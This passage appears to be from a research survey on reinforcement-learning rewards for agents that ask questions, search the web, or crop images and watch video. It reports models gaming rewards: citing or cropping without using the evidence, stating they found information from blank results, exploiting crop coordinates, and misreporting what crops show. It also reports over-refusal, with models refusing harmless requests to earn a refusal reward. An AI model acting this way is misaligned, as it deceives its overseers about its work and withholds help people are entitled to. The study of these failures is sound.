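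One result from the earlier study looks more like a proxy failing than like self-locking. Training with GRPO, another common algorithm, raised the share of successful preference estimates from 23.67% to 51.67%, but accuracy at recommending unseen films from the inferred preferences fell from 27.67% to 12.00%. If the same trained agent took both tests, its estimates scored better but it got worse at the task they were meant to support. An estimate counted as successful if its cosine similarity to the true weights exceeded 0.88. With true weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the starting guess of 0.5 for every weight already scores about 0.87, so an agent may be able to pass without learning much about what the user likes.

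### Reward gaming or failure to learn

Self-locking is arguably reward gaming because the agent found a way to score well without doing the work. A doctor's assistant that answers from the opening description could endanger a patient with an unusual history. The telecom agent found a different shortcut under ordinary training, increasingly guiding the user through repairs and using its own tools less, although the benchmark is meant to test its tool use. The self-locking study also cites search agents that had poor search habits after training that rewarded only outcomes.

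In theory, the reward does not match evidence use, the degree to which an answer would change if the replies changed. An agent that asks no questions and guesses correctly 60% of the time scores higher than one that guesses correctly 50% of the time and corrects 18% of its errors by asking questions, which brings its accuracy to 59%. If the designer wants answers based on the patient's replies, the reward ranks these two agents in the wrong order.

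The results with AREW support the view that the agents were not gaming their reward. The agents that earned more reward usually asked more informative questions too, and the telecom agent used its own tools more. If the agents had been gaming the reward, pursuing it more effectively should have had the opposite effect. Ordinary training had stopped at a policy that scored poorly even on the reward it was trained to maximize.

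The preference estimation results support the same conclusion. This task has no case description from which an agent could guess the user's tastes, and without that shortcut, ordinary training improved scores little. On PE-G with three attributes, it raised Qwen's score only from 10.00 to 18.33, and Llama's fell from 12.33 to 11.00.

Self-locking is therefore better described as a failure to gather information. If the designer wants answers based on the replies, the agent may still have learned to game the reward on MediQ, but a drop from 15% to 12% of errors corrected is too small to establish this. Repeating the "Unknown" test on agents trained with AREW would show whether their better questions also made their answers depend more on the replies.

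## Training experiments with agents that search for evidence

The diagnostic agents in the previous experiments could often answer from the case description without using the patient's replies. An agent that searches the web has more opportunity to take such shortcuts, because its language model already contains many of the facts it has to look up.

### What the usual reward pays for

A search agent works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search tool, reads the results, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe the usual reward as

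R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer,

where R_format checks that the agent wrote its reasoning, tool calls and answer in the required form, R_answer compares the answer with a reference, and λ sets the balance. The training experiments below all use versions of GRPO, in which the agent attempts each question several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. In the basic version, everything the agent wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, including every query.

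The content of the search results affects this reward only through the agent's answer. If the agent remembers the answer, it can search, ignore the results, and still earn full reward. It would earn the same reward without searching, but training makes searching more likely in general because searches in other attempts supply information the agent didn't know. The reward doesn't teach the agent to rely on the results when its memory is right.

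*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used to train many search agents lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of the study's 9,000 training questions. An agent trained on outcomes alone still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt, so GRPO, which learns by comparing the rewards of different attempts at the same question, could learn nothing from them. On the other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, training rewarded some attempts over others even though none could have found the full evidence. The agent may have found some answers in other passages, but it probably remembered or guessed many of them.

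Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than the differences between training methods. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the affected questions, the choice of Wikipedia copy changed accuracy by about one point or less.

### Tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues use the term *tool-call hacking* for cases where an agent earns high rewards for format and answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what its tools return. They describe two forms, in which the agent either comes to rely on a narrow set of tools or makes calls that have no effect on its reasoning. They restrict the term to tools that retrieve information, because a wrong result from a calculator or a failed program is easier to notice.

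Ma and colleagues base their claim of collapse on the entropy of tool choice, divided by its maximum so that 1 means equal use of every tool. This entropy fell during training for DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and answers. They also trained a version with more tools, DeepResearcher+, which sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. These shares give an entropy of about 0.2.

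Low entropy does not establish gaming, since one tool may be the best for most questions. DeepResearcher+ was less accurate than the version with fewer tools on five of seven question sets, as judged by a language model. This suggests that the tool it favored was not the best for most questions, but it also counts against gaming, because an agent exploiting a reward for correct answers should not have lost accuracy. The low entropy looks more like a failure to learn what the extra tools were for.

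To look for search calls that had no effect, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. Ma and colleagues say that they consistently saw the agent ignore the evidence in this way, but they show only one step and do not count how often it happened or how often the final answer stayed the same. The "Unknown" test on the diagnostic agents was more informative because it measured accuracy.

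### Proof-of-Use, reward by reward

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives every search result an identifier. Before reasoning about a set of results, the agent must state whether the set was helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the results it will use. The method includes three rewards based on this procedure.

The *citation reward* for a step is +1 if the statement is in the right form, the cited identifiers exist, and the agent cites something if and only if it says the results helped. Otherwise it is −1. The score for an attempt is the average of these rewards over its steps, or zero if the agent never used a tool.

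The *evidence-sensitive reward* tests whether the verdict on helpfulness depends on the results. If q is the probability that the model gives to "helpful" with the real results, and q′ is the probability after the trainer alters them, the reward is

s(q′ − q),

where s is −1 if the agent had said "helpful" and +1 if it had said "not helpful".

Suppose the agent has to find a film director's birthplace, and one of five results states that she was born in Lyon. The agent cites that result and calls it helpful with probability 0.90. The trainer then replaces the result's text with a passage about gardening. If the probability falls to 0.20, the reward is −1 × (0.20 − 0.90) = 0.70. If it falls only to 0.85, the reward is 0.05. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the trainer instead inserts a passage, written by a language model, that looks relevant but need not be true. A rise from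 0.10 to 0.60 then earns 0.50. In the main experiments, the trainer tests one step per attempt.

The *answer reward* mixes two scores from a language-model judge. One measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and the other whether the answer is correct. The weight on support is

α = σ(κ(τ − c̄)),

where c̄ is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold, κ sets how sharply the weight changes, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Support therefore counts for more while the agent is often wrong, and correctness takes over as it improves. The total reward is the plain average of the three parts, or −1 if the attempt breaks the basic format.

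That average can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Late in training, when correctness has almost all the weight in the answer reward, a wrong answer with perfect citations and the 0.70 from the example earns (1 + 0.70 + 0)/3, or about 0.57. A correct answer given without searching earns (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, if the missing evidence test counts as zero. A designer who wants correct answers would prefer the second attempt. This mismatch is theoretical, and the agent's accuracy suggests that it did little harm on these questions.

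Proof-of-Use scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than DeepResearcher+ with the judge on all seven question sets. Its lead was smaller when measured by word overlap with the reference answer, between 0.6 and 7.6 points, and other agents did better on three sets. Proof-of-Use was trained on a language-model judge's scores, so it may have learned to write answers that such a judge accepts. Adding a useless tool lowered DeepResearcher's score on a biomedical question set from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered Proof-of-Use's score only from 45.6 to 43.9.

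The Proof-of-Use agent also used its tools more evenly, though this may be partly because Ma and colleagues trained it before reinforcement learning on worked examples, written by GPT-5, that simulated calls to four tools. An agent trained only on those examples answered less well, scoring 45.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, compared with 67.2 for the full method.

In their ablations, Ma and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time. The clearest finding was that the support score matters. Training without it was unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and its performance levelled off lower. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one gave steadier training and better final results, which they take as confirming that the evidence-sensitive reward works. They do not discuss the run without that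 reward, which would have been the more direct test.

### Can an agent fake its use of evidence?

Each part of Proof-of-Use lets an agent pretend to use evidence. The citation reward checks that an identifier exists, not that the cited text is relevant, so an agent could call every set of results helpful and always cite the first result. The evidence-sensitive reward would catch this, because the agent's verdict would not change when the text did. But that reward tests only the verdict, so an agent could check whether the cited passage mentions the director, change its verdict when the passage is about gardening, and still earn the full 0.70 while answering "Lyon" from memory. The inserted passages also reward the agent for trusting text that looks relevant, whether or not it is true.

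A high support score is harder to get because the cited text must back the answer. However, an agent that would answer Lyon before searching can still look for a page that confirms it. Its answer would then be well supported, even though it might still have answered Lyon if every page had named Marseille.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, reward the agent for answers that depend on the text it retrieved. To test for this dependence, they delete all the retrieved text just before the agent answers, keep the question, the queries and the reasoning so far, and check whether the answer changes. Running this test on every attempt would take a lot of computation, so they train a small predictor to estimate the test's result from the model's internal activity, and retrain the predictor as the agent changes. A correct answer after a search earns credit for reliance in proportion to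 the estimated chance that the agent could not have answered without searching.

This test can miss cases where the agent did use the evidence. If the agent has already written "the page says she was born in Lyon" in its reasoning, deleting the page will not change the answer. The reward therefore slightly favours an agent that leaves the fact out of its reasoning until the last moment. For evaluation, Cheng and colleagues use a stricter test that replaces the fact containing the answer and counts how often the agent still gives the old answer. They report stronger dependence on the evidence, fewer searches and competitive accuracy.

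### Too many searches, then too few

Outcome-only training can also make an agent search when it does not need to. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way, and by step 50 it was searching in almost every attempt. The share of searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. Yet the share of questions it could answer without searching also rose, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

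The obvious correction is a fixed penalty for each search. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the agent searched far less, its accuracy stayed below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed around step 250. They call this reward hacking because the agent avoided the penalty by giving up searches it needed.

A fixed penalty per search is especially risky early in training. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.1 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If two searches raise a skilled agent's chance of a correct answer from 0.20 to 0.50, its expected reward rises by 0.30, which exceeds the total penalty of 0.20. A beginner that reads results badly might improve only from 0.20 to 0.30, a gain of 0.10 for the same penalty. The beginner earns more by not searching and then has no opportunity to become skilled, much as in information self-locking.

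SAAS sets the penalty for searching separately for each question. The agent makes one group of attempts with search switched off and another with it switched on. If at least two attempts succeed without search, every search on that question is penalized. If none succeeds without search but some succeed with it, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt. Otherwise there is no penalty. Attempts that end in a wrong answer are also exempt, and the scheme starts only after accuracy has stopped improving under the ordinary reward.

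Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with Search-R1, a widely used agent trained on outcomes alone, and HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps. The comparison used two models from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B model (%) | Searches per question | Accuracy, 7B model (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
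| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

On the larger model, SAAS was about one point less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions that it could have answered without searching, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1. The smaller model's accuracy was 45.8% when the penalty's start was delayed and 40.9% when the penalty was active from the beginning.

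The penalty applies to every search beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer, even though that answer may have been a guess. If one attempt guesses correctly after a single search, another that gathers all the evidence in three searches is penalized for two of them. On the larger model, only 6.3% of SAAS's searches came after the agent had enough evidence, compared with 18.9% for Search-R1. But an agent that stopped too early and guessed would also have a low percentage of such searches.

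### Shortcuts and unsupported answers

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of evidence directly. Their training questions link many conditions and leave the names out. A question might ask for a novel whose author studied under a certain chemist, who was born in a certain city and won a certain prize. Under an outcome-only reward, agents tended to find an answer that fitted the last few conditions and leave the others unchecked.

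Their *citation-aware rubric reward* breaks each question into single statements with the names left blank. A statement counts only if the agent's final response names everyone and everything in it, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer. The rubric score is the share of statements that pass, divided by the best share in the group of attempts. The total reward is

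(1 − α) × correct + α × correct × rubric score,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α is 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent documents it, and a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1.

The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's results on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. The context limit is the most text the agent can read and write. The last three rows are averages over questions that all the agents solved, with 10.1 statements per question.

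| | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome only | With rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the training context limit (%) | 12.2 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| Accuracy at twice that limit (%) | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements supported | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Statements supported and connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy at the training limit, but the number of supported statements fell. This is learned gaming if the true objective is an answer backed by evidence, although the fall is under one statement in ten. The shortcuts also reduced accuracy at twice the training limit, where agents were less accurate after outcome-only training than before it in four of eight comparisons (two model sizes on four sets of questions).

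Agents can game rubrics too. Without the connection requirement, any documented native of Ghent satisfies the statement that someone was born in Ghent. When Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1% on BrowseComp and from 50.2% to 44.0% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. They attribute the drops to the agents learning to collect true but unrelated facts. They also count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it opened.

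Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers did more damage, lowering accuracy below its level before reinforcement learning on all four sets of questions. Proof-of-Use also rewards citations in wrong answers, and may have avoided the same result only because its questions were easier or its other rewards compensated.

Both methods depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs by hand on ten attempts and found that it judged 95.1% of 164 statements correctly. Those attempts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show how well the judge performs against an agent trained to satisfy it.

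### Training search before answering

Another approach rewards the search and the answer at different times. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first give the agent a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in its search results. They then reward only an exactly correct final answer. They count an attempt as deficient if the agent never searches, repeats a query or issues an invalid one.

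| 3B model, all figures in % | Outcome only | After the search stage | After the answer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient attempts | 23.36 | 14.60 | 6.96 |
| Results contain the answer | 59.50 | 62.55 | 64.50 |
| Answer exactly correct | 36.00 | 29.2 | 40.33 |

Both measures of search improved, and so did the final answers. But the deficiency rate counts an attempt with no search as a fault, while Tang and colleagues want to encourage agents to skip searching when they know the answer. The rate could therefore fall partly because the agent makes more needless searches.

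The search stage is also one of the clearest cases of a search reward diverging from its purpose. For about 50 steps, answer accuracy rose along with the share of results containing the answer. Accuracy then dropped abruptly while that share kept rising. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the agent exploiting the search reward. Because that reward did not depend on the agent's answer, the agent may simply have lost the skill of answering, but this would still count as reward gaming by the usual definition. The researchers used the point where accuracy began to fall to decide when to switch stages. Agents that switched later took longer to recover and trained less stably.

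Outcome-only training gave an average accuracy of 33.6% over seven sets of questions. Rewarding search and answers together from the start raised this to 35.0%, and the two-stage method raised it to 36.3%. Adding the search reward and separating the stages therefore contributed about equally to the two-stage method's gain over outcome-only training.

### Does rewarding each search step help?

Researchers usually test a new reward against older methods that used different data, tools or search collections. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead trained agents with four methods, using the same code and questions for each. One method rewards only the outcome. GiGPO compares what the agent did next in similar situations across different attempts. IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's log-probability of the reference answer. Tree-GRPO branches several attempts from a shared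 beginning and compares them.

The outcome-only method had the highest average accuracy in three of five combinations of model and tool format, by 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. In the other two, it trailed the best method by 3.0 and 1.7 points. These results are evidence against the claim that rewarding search steps reliably helps, though they don't establish that outcome-only rewards are better.

To see how each method changed the searches, Zhao and colleagues compared each query on 2,000 questions with one that the untrained model wrote from the same search history. In the table, recall is the percentage of the supporting documents that a query found, and overlap is the percentage of its results that the agent had already seen. The untrained model's figures are in brackets.

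| Method | Searches per question | Recall | Overlap | Answer exactly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2.00 | 37.23 (41.73) | 4.20 (7.87) | 63.98 |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.58 (40.00) | 10.48 (7.64) | 63.50 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.09 (43.62) | 40.15 (36.02) | 66.08 |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.76 (42.55) | 26.51 (8.66) | 59.50 |

No training method improved every measure. GiGPO's queries found many more of the supporting documents, but the agent it trained searched least often. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which encourages short attempts by giving more credit to steps near the end. IGPO led to the most searches, and about 40% of the results were repeats. Most of that repetition came from searching for longer, since the untrained model's queries also overlapped by 36% when it continued from the same histories. Outcome-only training made queries less repetitive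 but also less likely to find the supporting documents.

IGPO's extra searches are surprising because its rewards for a question add up to the total rise in the log-probability of the answer, so a search that adds nothing should earn no reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these rewards dominate when the final answer is wrong, which pushes the agent to keep searching. IGPO still gave the most accurate answers on this sample, so some of the repetition may have been worthwhile. With a weaker model that had not been trained to follow instructions, IGPO averaged one search per question and 29.7% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues think such a model's probabilities are too unreliable to serve as a reward.

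The comparison used only a local document collection and questions that rarely need more than eight searches. It did not test rewards for citations or supported statements, so it does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. But it raises a doubt about the gains measured for SAAS and the two-stage method, which both trained on HotpotQA questions with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Some of those gains might come from how each method handles questions whose evidence is missing. Repeating the training with the corrected collection would show how much.

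## Training experiments with models that look at images and video

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, often miss small objects and fine print in large photographs. Several research groups therefore train them to crop a region, enlarge it and look again before answering. Choosing the region is a sensing decision, much like gaze control in simulated agents, but these models can also decide not to look again. A model that does enlarge a region can still ignore it, just as a search agent can ignore the pages it retrieves.

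### A tool score that was perfect at zero calls

In *S1-VL* (2026), the developer ScienceOne AI describes a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific questions about images. The model can write short programs that crop, enlarge or annotate the image, up to eight times per question. Its first reward was

R = 0.5 × answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool use.

The answer score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The consistency score averaged two judgements, whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last crop contained enough information to derive the correct answer. To discourage needless calls, the tool-use score was 1 for zero or one call and fell with each further call. During training, the model stopped calling the tool.

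The tool-use score cannot fully explain this, because it was the same for one call as for none. ScienceOne AI also attributes this to the consistency score, since a model that made no crop avoided the check on crops. If the reasoning always supports the answer and half of the crops pass the check, making one call lowers the consistency score from 1 to 0.75 on average, which lowers the reward by 0.075. Cropping would have to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points to offset this, which is a lot to expect of a model that is still learning to crop.

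The revised reward is

R = 0.5 × answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × tool use + 0.1 × bonus.

The bonus is 1 if the model makes at least one call. The tool-use score is now 0 for no calls, 1 for one call, and ½[1 + cos((n − 1)π/7)] for n calls from two to eight. A badly formatted response gets a total reward of −1. Together, the last two terms add 0 for no calls, 0.20 for one, 0.16 for four and 0.10 for eight.

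The table compares the two rewards for a correct answer with sound reasoning, assuming the consistency score depends only on the reasoning when there is no crop.

| Behaviour | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One crop that misses the evidence | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One crop that contains the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The revised reward is 0.15 higher for a crop in the right place than for one in the wrong place, so it encourages the model to aim. But it is also 0.05 higher for a useless crop than for no crop, even if the model could already read the answer from the whole image. Neither judgement measures whether the answer depends on the crop, so a model that has already recognised an object can crop it anyway and earn full reward.

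ScienceOne AI reports that the revised reward stopped the collapse. The final stage of training raised accuracy on HRBench-4K, a set of questions about high-resolution images, from 86.40% to 91.38%. Some of that gain may come from further practice at the task rather than from better crops. The reward used to produce the final model is also unclear. According to the paper's text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero, but the printed formula would give a wrong answer up to 0.50.

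ScienceOne AI calls the original collapse reward hacking. That label is fair if the true objective includes inspecting the image, but the published curves show rewards, so they do not establish that accuracy fell when the model stopped inspecting the image.

### What other rewards for zooming pay for

The same collapse can happen without a faulty tool score. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded only for correct answers gradually stopped zooming. They call this a learning trap. The model starts out bad at zooming, so it fails more often when it tries, and many training questions don't require it. This failure to gather information resembles the self-locking of agents that ask questions.

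Their remedy adds a bonus of

α × max(H − rate, 0)

to each attempt that uses a visual operation, where "rate" is the share of attempts at the same question that use one, and α sets the size of the bonus. A separate penalty applies if an attempt uses too many operations. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, give the target H as 30%. If only 10% of attempts zoom, each of them earns 0.2α, and once 30% do, the bonus disappears. This pays for practice, whatever the crop shows and whether or not the answer is right, but it stops paying once the model practises enough.

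*DeepEyes* (2025) presents a model that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. According to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its reward includes a bonus of 1 if the model answers correctly and zoomed at least once. This bonus is large enough to outweigh accuracy. If a correct answer is also worth 1, a model that never zooms and is right 80% of the time earns 0.80 on average, while one that always zooms and is right 50% of the time earns 1.00. *FaithEyes* (2026) argues that a bonus just for making tool calls makes them more frequent without making their results more helpful.

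According to Helm and Gurevych, Qwen3-VL's developers used a larger model to estimate how many tool calls each question needed, then rewarded Qwen3-VL for matching that number. This discourages looking too little or too much, but the model could still earn the reward with useless calls, such as three crops of empty sky when the estimate is three.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for what its crops contain. A judge receives the question and the crop, but not the model's reasoning or code, and decides whether the crop contains any useful evidence. The score is averaged over the model's tool calls, so the model gains nothing by making more good crops.

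The reward of Helm and Gurevych comes closest to paying for evidence use. After the model zooms, it writes some reasoning and an answer. The trainer then computes how probable the same text would have been if the crop had shown a different region, often one that partly overlaps the real one. If p is the text's probability with the real crop and p′ its probability with the substitute, the basic reward is

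log[2p/(p + p′)].

This is 0 if the text is equally probable with both crops, 0.41 if it is three times as probable with the real crop, and at most 0.69. In practice, the trainer compares the text token by token and limits the total. The reward applies only when the answer is correct.

Because the model writes the text that determines this reward, it can raise the score without choosing a better crop. Helm and Gurevych report that it could do this by changing the length of the text or by repeating words from before the zoom. Both problems appeared when the substitute crops were too easy to tell from the real ones, so the researchers gradually made them harder to distinguish. Two other model families learned to request crops with very round coordinates and told the crops apart by those digits instead of by the images. The researchers then kept the coordinates in the text fixed and changed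 only the image.

They also trained models with versions of the competing rewards, using the same data and starting from the same Qwen2.5 model. The table shows average accuracy on four general sets of image questions and on a synthetic test, in which the model must say whether a numbered cell in a grid shows a muffin or a chihuahua. Coverage is the average share of the relevant cell included in the last crop, excluding grids with only one cell.

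| Reward | General accuracy (%) | Grid accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, no zoom tool | 72.56 | 79.00 | |
| Bonus for zooming until the target rate | 74.34 | 78.65 | 48.57 |
| Bonus for zooming if the answer is correct | 74.83 | 86.60 | 90.41 |
| Contrast with a substitute crop | 75.40 | 83.70 | 86.78 |

The model scored 57.57% on the general questions before training. Training without any tool raised accuracy by 15 points, and the zoom rewards added only two or three more. Helm and Gurevych estimate that training without a tool accounts for about 80% of the gains that earlier work achieved with zooming.

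The grid results suggest that a bonus for calls can also lead a model to make useful ones. The model with the DeepEyes-style bonus aimed its crops well, and its accuracy fell from 86.60% to 77.00% when the researchers switched zooming off. The bonus doesn't check the crop, but it requires a correct answer, so a good crop makes the bonus more likely when a question is hard to answer from the whole image.

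### Aiming a crop and reading it

Helm and Gurevych assume during training that a correct answer indicates a good crop, but Hou and colleagues had found this assumption unreliable in earlier models. Hou and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner on V*, a set of questions about small objects in large images, and used GPT-4o to judge whether any of the crops contained an object that the question was about. At least one crop did for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The models must have got many of their other correct answers from the whole image or by guessing from the answer options.

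A well-aimed crop doesn't help if the model misreads it. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing each model's first crop on V* with either a view of the target object or a random region without it. They then checked whether the model's next statement was right about the target's presence.

| Model | Missed a visible target (%) | Reported an absent target (%) | Correct overall (%) |
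|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI, the paper's own model | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

DeepEyes almost always reported seeing the target, so its statements carried almost no information about the crop. It also reported the target in 94.1% of its own first crops that had missed it, so swapping the image doesn't explain this behavior. CodeV had the opposite fault and usually reported that the target wasn't there, even though its training rewarded cropping the right region. That reward scored the crop before the model had said anything about it, so it gave no direct incentive to read the crop correctly.

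Zhao and colleagues then reran the training of DeepEyes and tested the model at successive stages. Its rate of reporting absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. This is learned gaming if the true objective is an answer based on what the crop shows, because the model answered more questions correctly while its statements about the crops became less reliable, but it is an improvement if the objective is only a correct answer. The three older models zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it.

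Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problem lies more in the training questions than in the reward. A model that can answer without zooming earns full reward however badly it reads the crop, and as it gets better at answering from the whole image, fewer questions require the crop. FaithTwI therefore trains only on questions where supplying the correct crop currently raises the model's accuracy by a set amount. A further reward favours answering without zooming when the model can do so reliably. Accuracy on V* rose from 78.5% for the starting model to 90.1%.

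This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because their training data also included images in which they had hidden the target, so that the right response was to call the question unanswerable. Such examples directly train a model to give that response when the target isn't visible, and may account for part of the improvement.

### A model that stops depending on the video

A model can also stop using observations that it did not choose. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) studies a model that answers a multiple-choice question about frames from a video. The model does not choose the frames, so the experiment concerns how it uses evidence rather than how it gathers it.

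Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The test used 640 five-choice questions that were not in the training data. The model answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Xu measured *invariance*, the share of answers that stayed the same.

Invariance stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about the first 16 training steps, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, then levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed produced almost the same curve. Xu interprets the rise as the model suddenly starting to take a shortcut, answering from language patterns instead of using the video.

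To counter this, Xu subtracted a penalty λ whenever the answer was correct and shuffling left it unchanged. The final invariance was 0.91 without the penalty, 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 2. Accuracy also fell, from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 2. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflation.

But the penalty also makes some wrong answers earn more than correct ones. At a strength of 1, a well-formatted correct answer that shuffling doesn't change earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1. At a strength of 2, the correct answer earns −1. Any strength above 0.9 has this effect, so the model may have learned to make mistakes on questions it could have answered.

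Xu also reports how often answers were both correct and unchanged, which makes it possible to work out the other combinations.

| Answer to the ordered video | Reward at strengths 0, 1 and 2 | Share at 0 (%) | Share at 1 (%) | Share at 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes when shuffled | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Correct, unchanged | 1, 0, −1 | 78 | 47 | 38 |
| Wrong, changes when shuffled | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5 | 19 | 35 |
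| Wrong, unchanged | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 13 | 20 | 10 |

With a penalty of strength 1, the share of correct answers that didn't depend on frame order fell by 31 points. The share of correct answers that did depend on it rose by only 10 points, and the share of wrong answers rose by 21. With a penalty of strength 2, the first share fell by 40 points, and the other two rose by 13 and 27. A rise in wrong answers therefore accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the behaviour that Xu penalised. These are net changes across the whole test, so they don't show what happened to any one question, but much of the fall in invariance isn't evidence that the model watched the videos better.

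Questions that don't depend on frame order make the problem worse. Suppose the model responds to the ordered and shuffled frames in the same way, and that training samples the two answers independently. If each answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward at a strength of 1 is

0.1 + 0.9p − p².

This is highest when p is 0.45, where the model gets about 0.30, while a model that is always right gets nothing. The penalty would then train the model to answer such a question correctly less than half the time.

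The results suggest that many of the test questions don't depend on the order of events, although Xu describes them as doing so. Without the penalty, the model answered at least 78% of them correctly when the frames were shuffled, against 20% for random guessing. Shuffling leaves every frame visible. If the question is what a child does after picking up a ball, and one frame shows the child throwing it, the model can answer from that frame alone. High invariance therefore can't show whether a model ignores the video or uses the frames but ignores their order. Testing the model with blank frames would distinguish these two cases.

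The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu took copies of the unpenalised model from before, during and after the shortcut's onset and trained each for 50 more steps with a penalty strength of 1. Invariance fell to 0.60 in the earliest copy and to between 0.74 and 0.78 in the middle one. In the latest copy, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that the penalty works best before the shortcut has formed.

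Another of Xu's runs fits this conclusion poorly. It applied the same penalty from the first step, yet invariance rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. That run lasted 150 steps, so a late penalty may also work given more time. These results all come from one model in a single-author preprint, and only the unpenalised run had a second seed.

### Rewards for mentioning what is in the image

A trainer could avoid penalising correct answers by rewarding the model for describing visual evidence, but would need a reliable way to check the description. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using a task in which the model sees an image and a request, and must help if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. They used four sizes of Qwen3-VL and counted how often a larger vision-language model judged the trained model's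 response to be reward hacking.

The paper describes three kinds of hacking. In *decision hacking*, the model refuses harmless requests because the reward favours refusal. In *evidence hacking*, it mentions objects from the image to earn a bonus without basing its response on them. In *reward-form hacking*, it uses a template whatever the input.

The first of the three main rewards mostly scored whether the model refused. The second also rewarded words that appeared in a reference answer. The third added an evidence bonus for words from a prepared list of what the image showed, and a penalty for words in neither the list nor the reference. The table gives the percentage of responses judged to be reward hacking.

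| Model size (billions of parameters) | Refusal reward | With reference words | With evidence words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The smallest model trained on the refusal reward clearly learned to game it. Its reward rose during training, but the judge rated its responses about one point out of ten lower than those of the model before reinforcement learning. Rewarding words from the reference answer reduced hacking at every model size, but rewarding evidence words brought some of it back.

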